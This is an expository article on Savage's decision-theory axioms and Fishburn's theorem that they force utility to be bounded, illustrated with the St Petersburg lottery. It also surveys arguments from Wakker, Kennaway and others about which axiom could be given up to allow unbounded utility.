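# Savage's axioms and bounded utility: Fishburn's theorem and the dispute over unbounded utility

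## What do Savage's axioms say, and where does utility come from?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose without knowing how things will turn out. Its usual rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good the agent considers it. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the highest total. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage derived this rule from seven axioms about preference, a result known as Savage's theorem. An agent who obeys the axioms chooses as if guided by a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. In 1970 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proved that the same axioms imply that the utility function is bounded, meaning that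 all its values lie between two fixed finite numbers. Whether a rational agent's utility must be bounded is disputed, and the dispute goes back to an eighteenth-century gamble.

### The St Petersburg lottery

A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The probability of a first head on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected payoff is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

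which is infinite. Someone who maximised expected money would therefore give any finite sum for a single game. Hardly anyone would. At a price of $128, as Savage worked out, the player has 1 chance in 64 of at least breaking even and otherwise loses $64 or more.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramer answered it in 1728 by distinguishing money from the use people can make of it. Cramer suggested that a sum beyond ten or twenty million coins brings no more pleasure than ten or twenty million. Suppose the value of money is proportional to the amount up to 2²⁴ dollars, about 16.8 million, and constant above that. The first 24 terms of the sum contribute 1 each and the later terms together contribute 1 more, so the game is worth $25. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that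 utility grows as the logarithm of wealth, which makes the game worth $4 to a player with no other wealth.

The logarithm has no upper bound, however, so Bernoulli's answer does not work for all prizes. If the prizes grow fast enough that their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected utility is infinite again. Savage agreed with Cramer that the utility of cash must therefore be bounded, at least from above.

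Modern discussions therefore state the prizes in utility, so the player wins something, whether money or not, worth 2ⁿ units on the player's own scale. A bounded utility function allows the lottery paid in money, which then has a finite expected utility, but it rules out the lottery paid in utility because the larger prizes cannot exist. If nothing is worth more than 1,000 units to an agent, nothing can serve as the prize for a first head on the tenth toss, which has to be worth 1,024. Every prize in the utility lottery is finite, yet the lottery's expected utility exceeds the utility of each one. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it absurd to prefer a wager to everything it could pay.

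### States, consequences and acts

One of Savage's own examples illustrates the few basic concepts in his theory. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
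| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

A state is a complete description of how the world might be, as far as it matters to the decision. The table has two states. An event is a set of states. A consequence is what happens to the agent, or in the world, as a result of an act in a given state. The table has six consequences. An act assigns a consequence to every state, so each row of the table is an act.

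The cook has three acts open to her, but Savage counts all "arbitrary functions" from states to consequences as acts. With two states and six consequences, there are 36. One of them yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten and no omelet if it is good. No way of handling eggs will produce that result, but the cook must still rank the act. The 36 also include the constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that Savage's proof needs a constant act for every consequence, although he never lists this as an axiom. This assumption is demanding because one constant act destroys a good egg even in the state where the egg in question is rotten.

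The theorem also needs far more than two states. Suppose the cook can toss a coin forever, and a state describes both the egg and the whole sequence of tosses. There are now infinitely many states, and some acts have infinitely many possible consequences. If for every n there is a consequence worth 2ⁿ units, then the function that assigns this consequence to every state where the first head comes on toss n is an act. This act is the St Petersburg lottery paid in utility, and the agent has to rank it whether or not anybody could ever offer it.

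### The seven axioms

P1 requires the cook to have a single ranking of all acts, with ties allowed. She must prefer one of any two acts or be indifferent between them (completeness), and if the bowl is no better than the bin and the bin is no better than the saucer, then the bowl must be no better than the saucer (transitivity). Savage considered leaving some pairs of acts unranked, but guessed that this would prove "a blind alley".

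Under P2, the sure-thing principle, a preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they differ. Suppose two acts both yield a five-egg omelet if the egg is rotten, but if it is good, one yields a six-egg omelet and the other a five-egg omelet. If the cook prefers the six-egg act, she must still prefer it when both acts are changed to yield no omelet if the egg is rotten. Savage introduced the axiom with the example of a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the next election, and so buys it without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee (2021) object in *On rereading Savage* that this example fits dominance instead, because the businessman compares one pair of acts, while P2 connects the preferences in two pairs.

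P2 lets us define preference given an event. To compare two acts given that the egg is good, the cook changes them so that they give the same outcome as each other in every state where the egg is rotten, then compares the changed acts. By P2, it doesn't matter which outcomes they share. An event is null if she is indifferent between all acts given that event, which means she in effect treats it as impossible.

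P3 requires that, given any event that is not null, an agent prefers one consequence to another exactly when she prefers it outright. If the cook prefers six-egg omelets to five-egg omelets, she also prefers them given that an egg is rotten. This works only if the description of a consequence includes everything the agent cares about. A bathing suit is better than a tennis racket at the beach and worse elsewhere, so Savage would not count owning either one as a consequence, but he would count a swim with friends.

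P4 concerns bets. An agent who stakes a prize on an event receives the better of two consequences if the event occurs and the worse if it does not. Under P4, the agent's preference for staking a prize on one event rather than another does not depend on the prize. A cook who would rather stake a dollar on the egg being good than on the coin landing heads would make the same choice with a penny. P5 adds only that some consequence is better than another, so that there is a prize to stake.

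Under P6, if the agent strictly prefers act h to act g, then for any consequence x, however good or bad, the states can be divided into finitely many events such that h remains strictly preferred if g is changed to yield x on any one of those events, and also if h is changed to yield x on any one of them. Say the cook prefers the saucer to the bowl, and let x be a fire that destroys the kitchen. Twenty tosses of the coin have 1,048,576 possible sequences. If she would still choose the saucer when doing so would bring the fire on one of those sequences, whichever one it was, then twenty tosses divide the states finely enough for that change. If not, she can take more tosses.

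The axiom rules out single consequences of infinite value, since attaching such a consequence to any event that was not null would overturn the preference. Savage notes that Pascal took salvation to be infinitely good, and that people often speak of death as infinitely bad, though nobody who accepts the risk of crossing a street to greet a friend can really think so. Utility can be unbounded without any consequence having infinite value, because every consequence can have a finite utility while no finite number exceeds them all.

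P7 compares one act with the individual consequences of another. If, given an event B, each consequence that act g yields in the states of B is at least as good as act f, then g is at least as good as f given B. Likewise, if f is at least as good as each of those consequences given B, then f is at least as good as g given B. For example, breaking the egg into the saucer leads to a dirty saucer and either a six-egg or a five-egg omelet. If the cook considers each of these two outcomes, received for certain, at least as good as breaking the egg into the bowl, then by P7 breaking it into the saucer must be at least as good as breaking it into the bowl.

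### From preferences to probability and utility

Savage constructs probability first. One event is more probable than another for an agent if she would rather stake a prize on it, and P4 guarantees that this preference doesn't depend on which prize is offered. P1 to P5 order events by probability. P6 makes it possible to assign them numbers, because it ensures that the world can be divided into as many equally probable events as one likes. Suppose the cook regards all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses as equally probable. If she would rather bet that the egg is good than bet on a set of 716 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 717 than on the egg, then her probability that the egg is good lies between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or about 0.7. Finer divisions narrow the interval to a point. Savage proved that exactly one probability measure fits the ordering.

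The probability measure is finitely additive. If finitely many events are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. For an infinite sequence of such events, the sum may be less than the probability that one of them occurs. For example, each whole number can have probability zero even though some whole number is certain to be drawn.

Savage next derives utility, at first only for simple acts, those with finitely many possible consequences. He showed that preference between simple acts depends only on the probabilities of their consequences, so the agent can treat them as lotteries. Let the ruined omelet have utility 0 and the six-egg omelet utility 1. The utility of anything ranked between them is the one probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and having the six-egg omelet with probability p and the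 ruined one otherwise. For anything better than the six-egg omelet, the six-egg omelet becomes the certain option. A feast has utility 4 if the agent is indifferent between a six-egg omelet for certain and a 1-in-4 chance of the feast, with the ruined omelet otherwise. Utility is unbounded above if, for every chance, however small, some consequence is so good that the agent would give up the certain six-egg omelet for that chance of it.

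Suppose the procedure gives a utility of 0.98 to the six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash and 0.78 to the five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash. If the probability of a good egg is 0.7, using the saucer has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.92. Using the bowl has an expected utility of 0.7, so the cook chooses the saucer.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, gives another function that ranks simple acts the same way, and no other changes do. If one of these functions is bounded, all of them are.

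Much of this second stage comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose work in the 1940s revived the idea of utility. Savage describes his own treatment of utility as virtually copied from theirs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as in a lottery with known odds, and put their axioms on preferences among lotteries. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had earlier derived probabilities from betting behaviour. According to Pawitan and Lee, the betting argument derives probability by treating the value of money as fixed, von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument derives utility by treating probability as fixed, and Savage derived both from preferences alone.

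Von Neumann and Morgenstern's basic theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and it doesn't require utility to be bounded. For example, an agent who ranks these lotteries by expected money satisfies every axiom, even if prizes can be arbitrarily large. The agent doesn't have to rank the St Petersburg lottery, which has infinitely many prizes and so lies outside the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore mistaken, as far as the basic theorem goes, when it lists their axioms among those that entail a bounded utility function.

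### Acts with infinitely many consequences

Savage's acts include such lotteries, and P1 to P6 do not guarantee that an agent ranks them by expected utility. Savage gave an example in which the consequences are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. The states are the positive whole numbers, each with probability zero, but the even numbers together have probability 1/2. An agent scores each act by its expected value plus a bonus equal to the probability that the act yields something arbitrarily close to 1. Simple acts earn no bonus, because each has only finitely many consequences and the largest is less than 1, so the agent ranks them by expected utility.

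Let f be the act that yields 0 on odd numbers and 1 − 1/n on each even number n. Its expected value is 1/2 and its bonus is 1/2, so its score is 1, which is higher than the score of any single consequence. Let g be the act that yields 1/2 on odd numbers and otherwise matches f. Its score is 3/4 + 1/2 = 1.25. Since f is better than every consequence of g, P7 requires f to be at least as good as g. The agent prefers g, so it violates P7 even though it satisfies P1 to P6.

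With P7 added, Savage could prove that expected utility ranks all bounded acts, meaning those whose utilities lie, with probability one, between two fixed numbers. The proof divides the range between these numbers into thin bands. P7 keeps the act's value in each band between that band's limits, so a simple act with nearly the same expected utility can replace it, and the error approaches zero as the bands get thinner. The proof needs finitely many bands, and an unbounded range cannot be divided into finitely many thin ones.

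In the first edition (1954), Savage left open whether expected utility also ranks acts whose utilities are unbounded. He did not find such acts interesting enough to pursue, partly because he thought Cramer's reasoning was a fair ground for postulating that utility is bounded. He did not adopt that postulate, though, because statisticians often find it convenient to let the penalty for a wrong estimate grow with the square of the error, which makes the penalty unbounded. He thought bounded utility was an optional addition to his seven axioms, and did not know that they already implied it.

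## Why do the axioms force utility to be bounded?

Fishburn's 1970 proof combines two facts that were already in the first edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*. Savage showed there that an agent must be indifferent between any two acts that are each better than every consequence. Two pages later he remarked that acts of infinite utility are easy to construct if utility is unbounded. In the 1972 edition, Savage added a footnote saying that he and Fishburn had discovered, "to my surprise", that the postulates imply bounded utility. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) also credits both men with the discovery.

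### The proof

Suppose that utility has no upper bound. Then for every n there is a consequence worth at least 2ⁿ units. To keep the arithmetic simple, let xₙ be worth exactly 2ⁿ. We also need mutually exclusive events B₁, B₂, B₃, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, Bₙ can be the event that the first head comes on toss n. The states in which the coin never lands heads have probability zero, and we can add them to B₁. Even without a coin, P1 to P6 imply that such events exist, because under those axioms every event has a part with exactly half its probability.

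Let f be the act that yields xₙ on Bₙ. This is the St Petersburg lottery with prizes measured in utility, and under P1 the agent must rank it. Let g be the same act with a better first prize, x₂ instead of x₁. The proof also uses capped versions of f, in which one prize replaces all the larger ones.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
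| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … | |
| f | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … | infinite |
| f capped at 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | … | 4 |
| g | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | … | infinite |

The capped versions are simple acts, so P1 to P6 already imply that the agent ranks them by expected utility. A cap at 2ᴺ gives an expected utility of N + 1, by the same sum as for Cramer's cap on the value of money.

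Capping f at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gives an expected utility of 1,001, so the agent prefers the capped act to a consequence worth 1,000. The capped act differs from f only if the first head comes after toss 1,000. Given that event, the capped act yields x₁₀₀₀ for certain, and by P3 every prize that f could yield is better than x₁₀₀₀. P7 then makes f at least as good as the capped act given that event. Since the two acts coincide in all other states, P2 makes f at least as good overall. By transitivity, which is part of P1, f is better than the consequence worth 1,000. The same argument works for any other consequence if the cap is high enough, so f is better than every consequence, including every prize it could pay.

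The same holds for g, since capping it at 2ᴺ gives N + 2 for any N above 1. Every consequence of g is therefore worse than f, so by P7, f is at least as good as g. Every consequence of f is likewise worse than g, so g is at least as good as f, and the agent must be indifferent between them.

B₁ has probability 1/2, so it is not null, and by P3 the agent prefers x₂ to x₁ given B₁. The acts f and g coincide outside B₁, so by P2 the agent prefers g to f. This contradicts the agent's indifference between them, so the supposition was false and utility has an upper bound.

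The better prize has to fall on an event of positive probability. Because Savage's probabilities need only be finitely additive, an act can be better in every state without being preferred. Suppose the states are the positive whole numbers, each with probability zero. If one act is worth 1 − 1/n in state n and another is worth 1 − 1/(2n), the second is better in every state, but both have an expected utility of 1, so an agent who satisfies all seven axioms is indifferent between them. Fishburn's proof avoids this problem by improving f only on B₁.

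The proof that utility is bounded below is the same with preferences reversed. Savage points out that his axioms still hold if every preference is reversed, so each theorem has a counterpart with better and worse exchanged. If there were consequences worth −2, −4, −8 and so on, one act could yield them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and a second act could differ only in yielding −4 instead of −2 on the event with probability 1/2. Both acts would be worse than every consequence, so P7 would require the agent to be indifferent between them. But P2 and P3 would require the agent to prefer the first act, because its penalty on that event is smaller.

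### Why infinite expected utility is not itself the contradiction

P1 to P6 allow an act to be better than every consequence, so f's infinite expected utility does not by itself rule f out, even though each consequence has finite utility. The contradiction arises because P7 allows only one level of value above the consequences, while P2 and P3 require two.

An example that Savage proposed in correspondence shows the conflict. The consequences are the numbers from 0 upwards, and the utility of each is the number itself. An agent ranks acts by expected utility and treats all acts with infinite expected utility as equally good. One act yields 2 if the first toss lands heads, another yields 4, and both yield 0 on tails. Their expected utilities are 1 and 2, so the agent prefers the second. Now suppose that both acts instead yield the rest of the St Petersburg lottery on tails. The acts are then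 f and g, and the agent is indifferent between them because both have infinite expected utility. This violates P2, since the change affected only states in which the two acts have the same consequences. The agent's ranking satisfies the other six axioms.

With bounded utility, the proof fails at its first step. Suppose the prize for a first head on toss n has utility 1,000 − 1,000/2ⁿ, which gives 500, 750, 875 and so on, always below 1,000. The lottery's expected utility is about 667, so receiving the second prize for certain is better than the lottery. The same is true whatever the bound, if the prizes are scaled to it.

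Even when utility is bounded, an act can be better than every consequence, at least if probability is only finitely additive. For example, if every consequence is worth less than 1, the act worth 1 − 1/n in state n can be better than all of them. But for any distance from the upper bound, however small, such an act must yield something within that distance with probability one. Substituting a better prize on an event of positive probability therefore cannot raise the act's expected utility, and the agent can be indifferent between all such acts without contradiction.

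### What follows from the bound

Since utility is bounded, every act is bounded. Savage's 1954 result that expected utility ranks all bounded acts therefore covers every act, as Fishburn notes in a later review of expected utility theories.

The bound also rules out the statisticians' squared-error penalty, taken literally. Savage himself thought that the true penalty for very large errors never grows with their square. Such errors are usually so improbable that misjudging the penalty for them does little harm. He was making an observation about particular problems, but the theorem implies that the penalty must be bounded for any agent who obeys the axioms.

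The theorem puts no limit on how large the bound may be. Any bounded utility function that is not constant, combined with a probability measure that can divide every event in any proportion, produces a ranking that satisfies all seven axioms. For example, an agent who satisfies the axioms could assign a change of x dollars in wealth the utility x/(|x| + 10,000). The values lie between −1 and 1, and the agent would pay about $13 to play the St Petersburg game for money. Another agent who satisfies the axioms could replace 10,000 with 10 billion in the formula, which keeps the same bounds, and would pay about $33.

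Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, the height of the bound can be measured only against the difference in utility between two consequences. For the cook, a ruined omelet has utility 0 and a six-egg omelet has utility 1. If nothing is worth as much as 1,000 to her, she will never give up a certain six-egg omelet for a 1-in-1,000 chance of something better, with a ruined omelet otherwise. If the bound is 10¹⁰⁰, she may accept chances almost as small as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The axioms imply only that some chance is too small for her to accept, however good the prize.

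The axioms also do not imply that there is a best consequence. In the dollar example, more money is always better, and no sum has a utility of 1. An agent with bounded utility can always prefer more to less, as long as the gains in utility add up to a finite amount.

### The same result from other axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to lotteries with known probabilities, allow utility to be unbounded as long as each lottery has finitely many prizes. Fishburn (1968) notes in *Utility Theory* that the statisticians David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick extended the theory to lotteries with countably infinitely many prizes by strengthening the independence axiom. In its ordinary form, this axiom implies that replacing one part of a lottery with something at least as good does not make the lottery worse. The stronger form extends this to infinitely many replacements at once. Fishburn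 (1967) adopted their setting in *Bounded Expected Utility* and added the condition that the agent ranks every lottery in this larger class, which forces utility to be bounded.

A single lottery then produces the contradiction. The axioms give every lottery a finite value, and the value of a compound lottery is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Let L be the St Petersburg lottery and let Rₙ be what remains of it if the first n tosses all land tails. Each of the first n prizes contributes 1, so

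value of L = n + (value of Rₙ)/2ⁿ.

Every prize in Rₙ is better than x₁, which is worth 2, so by the stronger independence axiom Rₙ is worth at least 2. The value of L is therefore greater than n for every n, so it cannot be finite. The proof from Savage's axioms needs g as well as f because those axioms do not directly assign a finite value to every act.

In this argument, the stronger independence axiom can be replaced by the weaker assumption that a sure prize is not better than a lottery if it is worse than every prize the lottery could give. Fishburn's review calls a condition of this kind "very appealing". The argument needs some such condition because the ordinary axioms do not tie the value of an infinite lottery to the values of its prizes. Fishburn constructed a ranking that satisfies the ordinary axioms but has unbounded utility. In this ranking, the nth prize is worth n, and some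 lotteries with infinitely many prizes are worth 0.

Whether utility must be bounded depends just as much on which lotteries the axioms cover. In *Unbounded Expected Utity* (1975), Fishburn gave axioms for a collection of lotteries that need only contain the mixtures of any two of its members. The collection may include some lotteries with infinitely many prizes, but every lottery in it has a finite expected utility. Utility can then be unbounded, since the St Petersburg lottery need not belong to the collection.

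Wakker reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow found that utility must be bounded in an axiom system similar to Savage's. Arrow's system includes a condition called monotone continuity, which applies to any series of events in which each event contains the next and no state belongs to all of them. An example is the series "the first head comes after toss n", once the states with no heads are put in B₁. If an agent prefers one act to another, the agent must still do so after either act is changed to yield some fixed consequence on the nth event, once n is large enough.

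P6 requires less than monotone continuity, because it requires only that some suitable division of the states exists. If the agent divides them by tossing a second coin, a change made only on heads or only on tails leaves half the chance of every large prize in g, so the act's expected utility stays infinite. Under monotone continuity, the change can remove all the large prizes at once.

That is enough for a contradiction without P7. The agent prefers g to f, because g has the better first prize. If g is changed to yield x₁ whenever the first head comes after toss n, then for a large enough n it must still be better than f. The changed act is simple, meaning that it has only finitely many consequences, so its expected utility is finite. But no simple act can be better than f, because it would also have to be better than f with x₁ replacing all prizes after toss n, for every sufficiently large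 n. The expected utility of those versions of f is slightly more than n, so it eventually exceeds that of any simple act.

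## Which axiom could be given up to keep utility unbounded?

Anyone who accepts Fishburn's theorem must either accept that utility is bounded or reject something in Savage's theory. On the forum LessWrong, Sniffnoy took the theorem as a good reason to believe that utility is bounded. Richard Kennaway replied in *Utility need not be bounded* that the theorem reveals a flaw in the axioms.

The case for Sniffnoy's side is that utility can be unbounded without P7, but then nothing guarantees that the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility when acts have infinitely many possible consequences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's basic theorem doesn't provide that guarantee either.

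Another argument for the bound is that one should reason from preferences to utility, not the reverse. Someone who starts from the utility numbers sees no reason for them to have a limit, but the numbers only summarise preferences that satisfy the axioms. This is right about what utility is, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because unboundedness is itself a pattern of preference among simple acts, in which no chance is too small to accept if the prize is good enough. Sniffnoy takes the axioms as evidence against this pattern, but someone who finds it reasonable can take it as evidence against the axioms.

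Dropping P3 changes nothing, because the other six axioms imply it. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) report this recent discovery by Lorenz Hartmann in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, and show that none of the other six is redundant in this way.

Dropping P6 allows worlds with finitely many states, where every act is simple and an agent can maximise expected money without limit. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, replace P6 with two weaker conditions that some finite worlds satisfy. One of their examples has infinitely many states, and its consequences are the rational numbers. Each number is its own utility, so utility is unbounded. But their theorem covers only simple acts, which puts it on the second horn of the dilemma.

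### Giving up P7

Savage thought P7 was in the spirit of the sure-thing principle. As Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023), he used that name for an informal idea of dominance behind several of his axioms, not only P2.

P7 looks less obvious if some acts are better than every outcome they can yield. Suppose a St Petersburg lottery pays its prizes in units of utility, and one shop sells a ticket for 1 unit while another sells the same ticket for 2. Every possible result of the more expensive ticket is finite, so it is worse than the cheaper ticket itself. Every possible result of the cheaper ticket is also worse than the more expensive ticket itself. P7 therefore requires indifference between the two, although the cheaper ticket leaves the buyer one unit better off however the coin lands.

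Dropping P7 also seems to do little harm. An agent who violates only P7 still ranks simple acts by expected utility, so a bookmaker who can offer only finite gambles cannot exploit the agent.

Savage's example of an agent who breaks only P7 was the one who adds a bonus for the probability of getting arbitrarily close to 1. Harju and colleagues give a simpler example. States and consequences are both the positive whole numbers, and each state has probability zero. The agent dislikes the consequence 1 and is indifferent between all the others, but also values for its own sake the probability that an act yields more than m, in the limit as m grows. The act that yields n in every state n scores 1 on this count. The act that yields n in each even state n, and 2 in odd states, scores 1/2. The agent prefers the first act, but P7 requires indifference because both acts are better than every consequence.

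Utility is bounded in both examples. They show that P1 to P6 do not tie the value of an infinite act to the values of its consequences, but they do not show what happens when utility is unbounded.

One could look for a weaker axiom that restores the tie without restoring the bound. Fishburn proposed a weaker axiom in an exercise in his 1970 book, and Savage called it "an appropriate weakening of P7" in a footnote. It compares acts only with sure consequences. If, given some event, a consequence is no better than anything an act yields, then it is no better than the act given that event. The same holds with the preference reversed. Savage's bonus-seeking agent satisfies this axiom, because an act that never yields more than some number below 1 earns no bonus and so cannot be better than that number, and a bonus never makes an act worse.

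The weaker axiom blocks the proof given earlier, which used P7 to compare the infinite acts f and g with each other. (Recall that f is the St Petersburg lottery, and g is the same except that its first prize is x₂, worth 4, instead of x₁, worth 2.) Utility must still be bounded above, however, because P6 can do the missing work:

1. The agent prefers g to f. By P6, the states can be divided into finitely many events such that g remains better than f after it is changed to yield x₁ on any one of them.
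2. The prizes of f contribute an infinite amount to its expected utility. Since there are finitely many events, the prizes on at least one of them, A, contribute an infinite amount. Change g to yield x₁ on A.
3. The changed g and f still coincide outside A and B₁, the event of a first head on toss 1. By P2, the preference between them survives if both acts yield x₁ in all those other states.
4. What is left of g is now a simple act that never yields anything better than x₂. What is left of f still yields its original prizes on A. If those prizes are capped, its expected utility is finite but exceeds 4 once the cap is high enough.
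5. By Fishburn's weaker axiom, what is left of f is at least as good as its capped version, which is better than what is left of g. This contradicts step 3.

The argument uses only the half of the weaker axiom under which an act is at least as good as any consequence that is no better than anything the act yields. Any agent who ranks all acts, satisfies P1 to P6 and has utility unbounded above must therefore violate that half, preferring some sure consequence to an act that could not turn out worse. The agent can even rank the St Petersburg lottery below its own smallest prize, since P1 to P6 do not determine the lottery's value. A bookmaker with finite gambles could not profit from this preference, but the violation is much more serious than P7's abstract wording suggests.

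### Leaving some acts unranked

Wakker notes that others had mostly blamed P6 and P7 for the bound, but he blames completeness. Once utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite or undefined expected utility, and he knew of no "sensible" complete ordering of them.

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends completeness over all acts as unrestrictive, arguing that one can always add options without changing an agent's existing preferences. Fishburn's theorem provides a counterexample to this claim. If an agent's preferences among simple acts give an unbounded utility function, no ranking of all acts both agrees with those preferences and satisfies the seven axioms.

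Wakker's theorem applies to any collection of acts that includes all simple acts and, for every other act, enough of its capped versions. The agent must rank every pair in the collection. P2, P3 and P6 need to hold only for simple acts, and a variant of P7 compares infinite acts with simple ones. Two more conditions cover unbounded acts.

The first is that every act in the collection is exactly as good as some simple act. This excludes the St Petersburg lottery, which is better than every simple act.

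The second is truncation-continuity. If an act is better than some simple act, it must still be better when its prizes are capped at some sufficiently high level. If it is worse than some simple act, it must still be worse when all its outcomes below some sufficiently low level are raised to that level. Consider a lottery that pays n units, not 2ⁿ, if the first head comes on toss n. Its expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. An agent who prefers it to a consequence worth 1.99 still prefers it when prizes are capped at 8, because the capped lottery is worth about 1.992.

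Truncation-continuity is needed mainly for acts with both unlimited gains and unlimited losses. Suppose the first head comes on toss n, and the player wins 2ⁿ units if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ if n is even. The expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, and the running total of the expected-value terms alternates between 1 and 0. An agent could rank this lottery equal to receiving nothing, which would satisfy the first condition. The lottery would then be better than a sure loss of 1 unit, but with any cap on the gains it would be worse than every sure loss, because the expected losses would still be infinite. Truncation-continuity therefore excludes this ranking.

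When the conditions hold, the agent ranks every act in the collection by its expected utility, which is always finite, even though utility itself may be unbounded. This covers most of what statisticians wanted from unbounded utility. For example, a squared-error penalty is allowed if the errors are normally distributed, because the expected penalty is then finite.

Toulet (1986), in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, had already relaxed completeness in Savage's theory for the same purpose. Wakker thought her model left several problems open, including how to define which acts "may be compared" and what to do when utility is unbounded in both directions. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) also traces Savage's bound to the requirement that the agent rank all acts. Its formula for the value of an act adds a separate term for the unbounded part of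 the act's utility, which the paper calls a bubble. The term vanishes if preferences satisfy a further coherence condition.

Leaving two acts unranked differs from being indifferent between them, despite the obvious objection that an agent who faces both has to take one either way. If the agent is indifferent, any improvement to one act should decide the choice, whereas a small improvement may not decide it if the agent has no ranking. A drawback of Wakker's solution is that it offers no guidance about the excluded acts, even in easy cases. For example, it does not imply that buying the St Petersburg ticket for 1 unit is better than buying the same ticket for 2.

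In practice, Savage did something similar. He saw "no serious objection" to assuming that agents rank acts by expected utility, with infinite values allowed. His example in correspondence shows that this assumption violates P2 when utility is unbounded, but he did not rely on the assumption. After proving his theorem for bounded acts, he said he would use expected utility whenever it was finite and would not try to compare other acts. He doubted that any act has infinite utility, "theological questions aside", but he did not postulate a bound because he found squared error convenient. He advised only caution in problems with unbounded utility.

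Recent work gives another reason to doubt that an agent should rank every function from states to consequences. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post that reports joint work with Jingni Yang, argues that the axioms usually make some acts tie with acts that are better in every state, as in the earlier example of two acts with an expected utility of 1. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper from 2026, connects the problem to Savage's requirement that all acts be ranked and all events have probabilities. Under this requirement, an event of positive probability can consist of infinitely many parts of probability zero. An act can then be improved on every part, by amounts that shrink towards zero, without raising its expected utility. This happens even when utility is bounded, so accepting the bound does not remove every difficulty of having so large a set of acts.

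### Building infinite acts from finite ones

Kennaway's *Utility need not be bounded* also restricts the set of acts, but its axioms build that set from simple acts and admit infinite acts only as limits of simple ones. Every ranking that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's, and his axioms allow rankings with unbounded utility as well.

He explains the idea by an analogy with integration. Suppose we measure the size of a function on the real numbers by the area under its curve. Some functions have a finite area and some an infinite one. Others have no defined area, such as the sine wave, whose area counted from zero goes up and down forever as the range widens. Mathematicians start with functions whose area is obvious, extend the definition to limits as far as it will go, and accept that some functions have no integral. He argues that it would be silly to solve the problem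 by declaring that the real numbers are bounded. If we treat lotteries as mathematicians treat functions, the lottery that pays n units is worth 2, the St Petersburg lottery is worth infinity, and the lottery with alternating gains and losses has no value.

Kennaway calls acts of infinite value "second-class citizens" because the theory does not distinguish between them. The Petrograd lottery, which raises every prize in the St Petersburg lottery by one unit, has the same infinite value, so the agent is indifferent between the two. P2 therefore fails, as it does for the agent Savage described in correspondence. Kennaway accepts this failure, and thinks P2 seems reasonable only if one ignores infinite games.

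One commenter suggested using a number system in which infinite quantities can differ by one, so that the Petrograd lottery comes out better than the St. Petersburg lottery. This could save P2, but it would violate P6. No matter how the states are divided into finitely many events, some event carries an infinite part of the Petrograd lottery's value. Replacing the prizes on that event with a fixed consequence removes far more value than the lottery's one-unit advantage.

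Another commenter objected that excluding awkward cases makes any problem easy. Kenneth Arrow's theorem proves that no voting system meets a certain list of conditions, but one could escape it in the same way, by ignoring the elections in which a favoured system breaks them. The commenter added that people can give some credence to being offered an excluded lottery and can say what they would choose, so a theory that leaves out these preferences does not describe those people. Kennaway replied that he gives such offers essentially no credence, since whoever made one would need infinite resources, and that they lie outside the scope of his theory. He also said that he excludes less than Savage does, because Savage's axioms rule out even the harmless lottery that pays n units.

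That last reply is correct about lotteries whose prizes are stated in utility, but the two theories exclude them differently. Savage's theory has no such lotteries because it has no such prizes, and it ranks every act that can be built from the consequences that do exist. Suppose the alternating lottery is paid in dollars, and an agent gives a change of x dollars in wealth the bounded utility x/(|x| + 10,000). The lottery then has the same expected utility in whatever order the terms are added, and the agent values it at about 50 cents. If utility is instead proportional to money, Kennaway's theory allows every prize and every sequence of tosses but assigns no value to the act that combines them. The point about infinite resources doesn't help much either, because it applies equally to the lottery that pays n units, which Kennaway admits. Moreover, an act in Savage's sense doesn't need anybody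 to offer it, only consequences that depend on the state of the world.

### A theory without arbitrary acts

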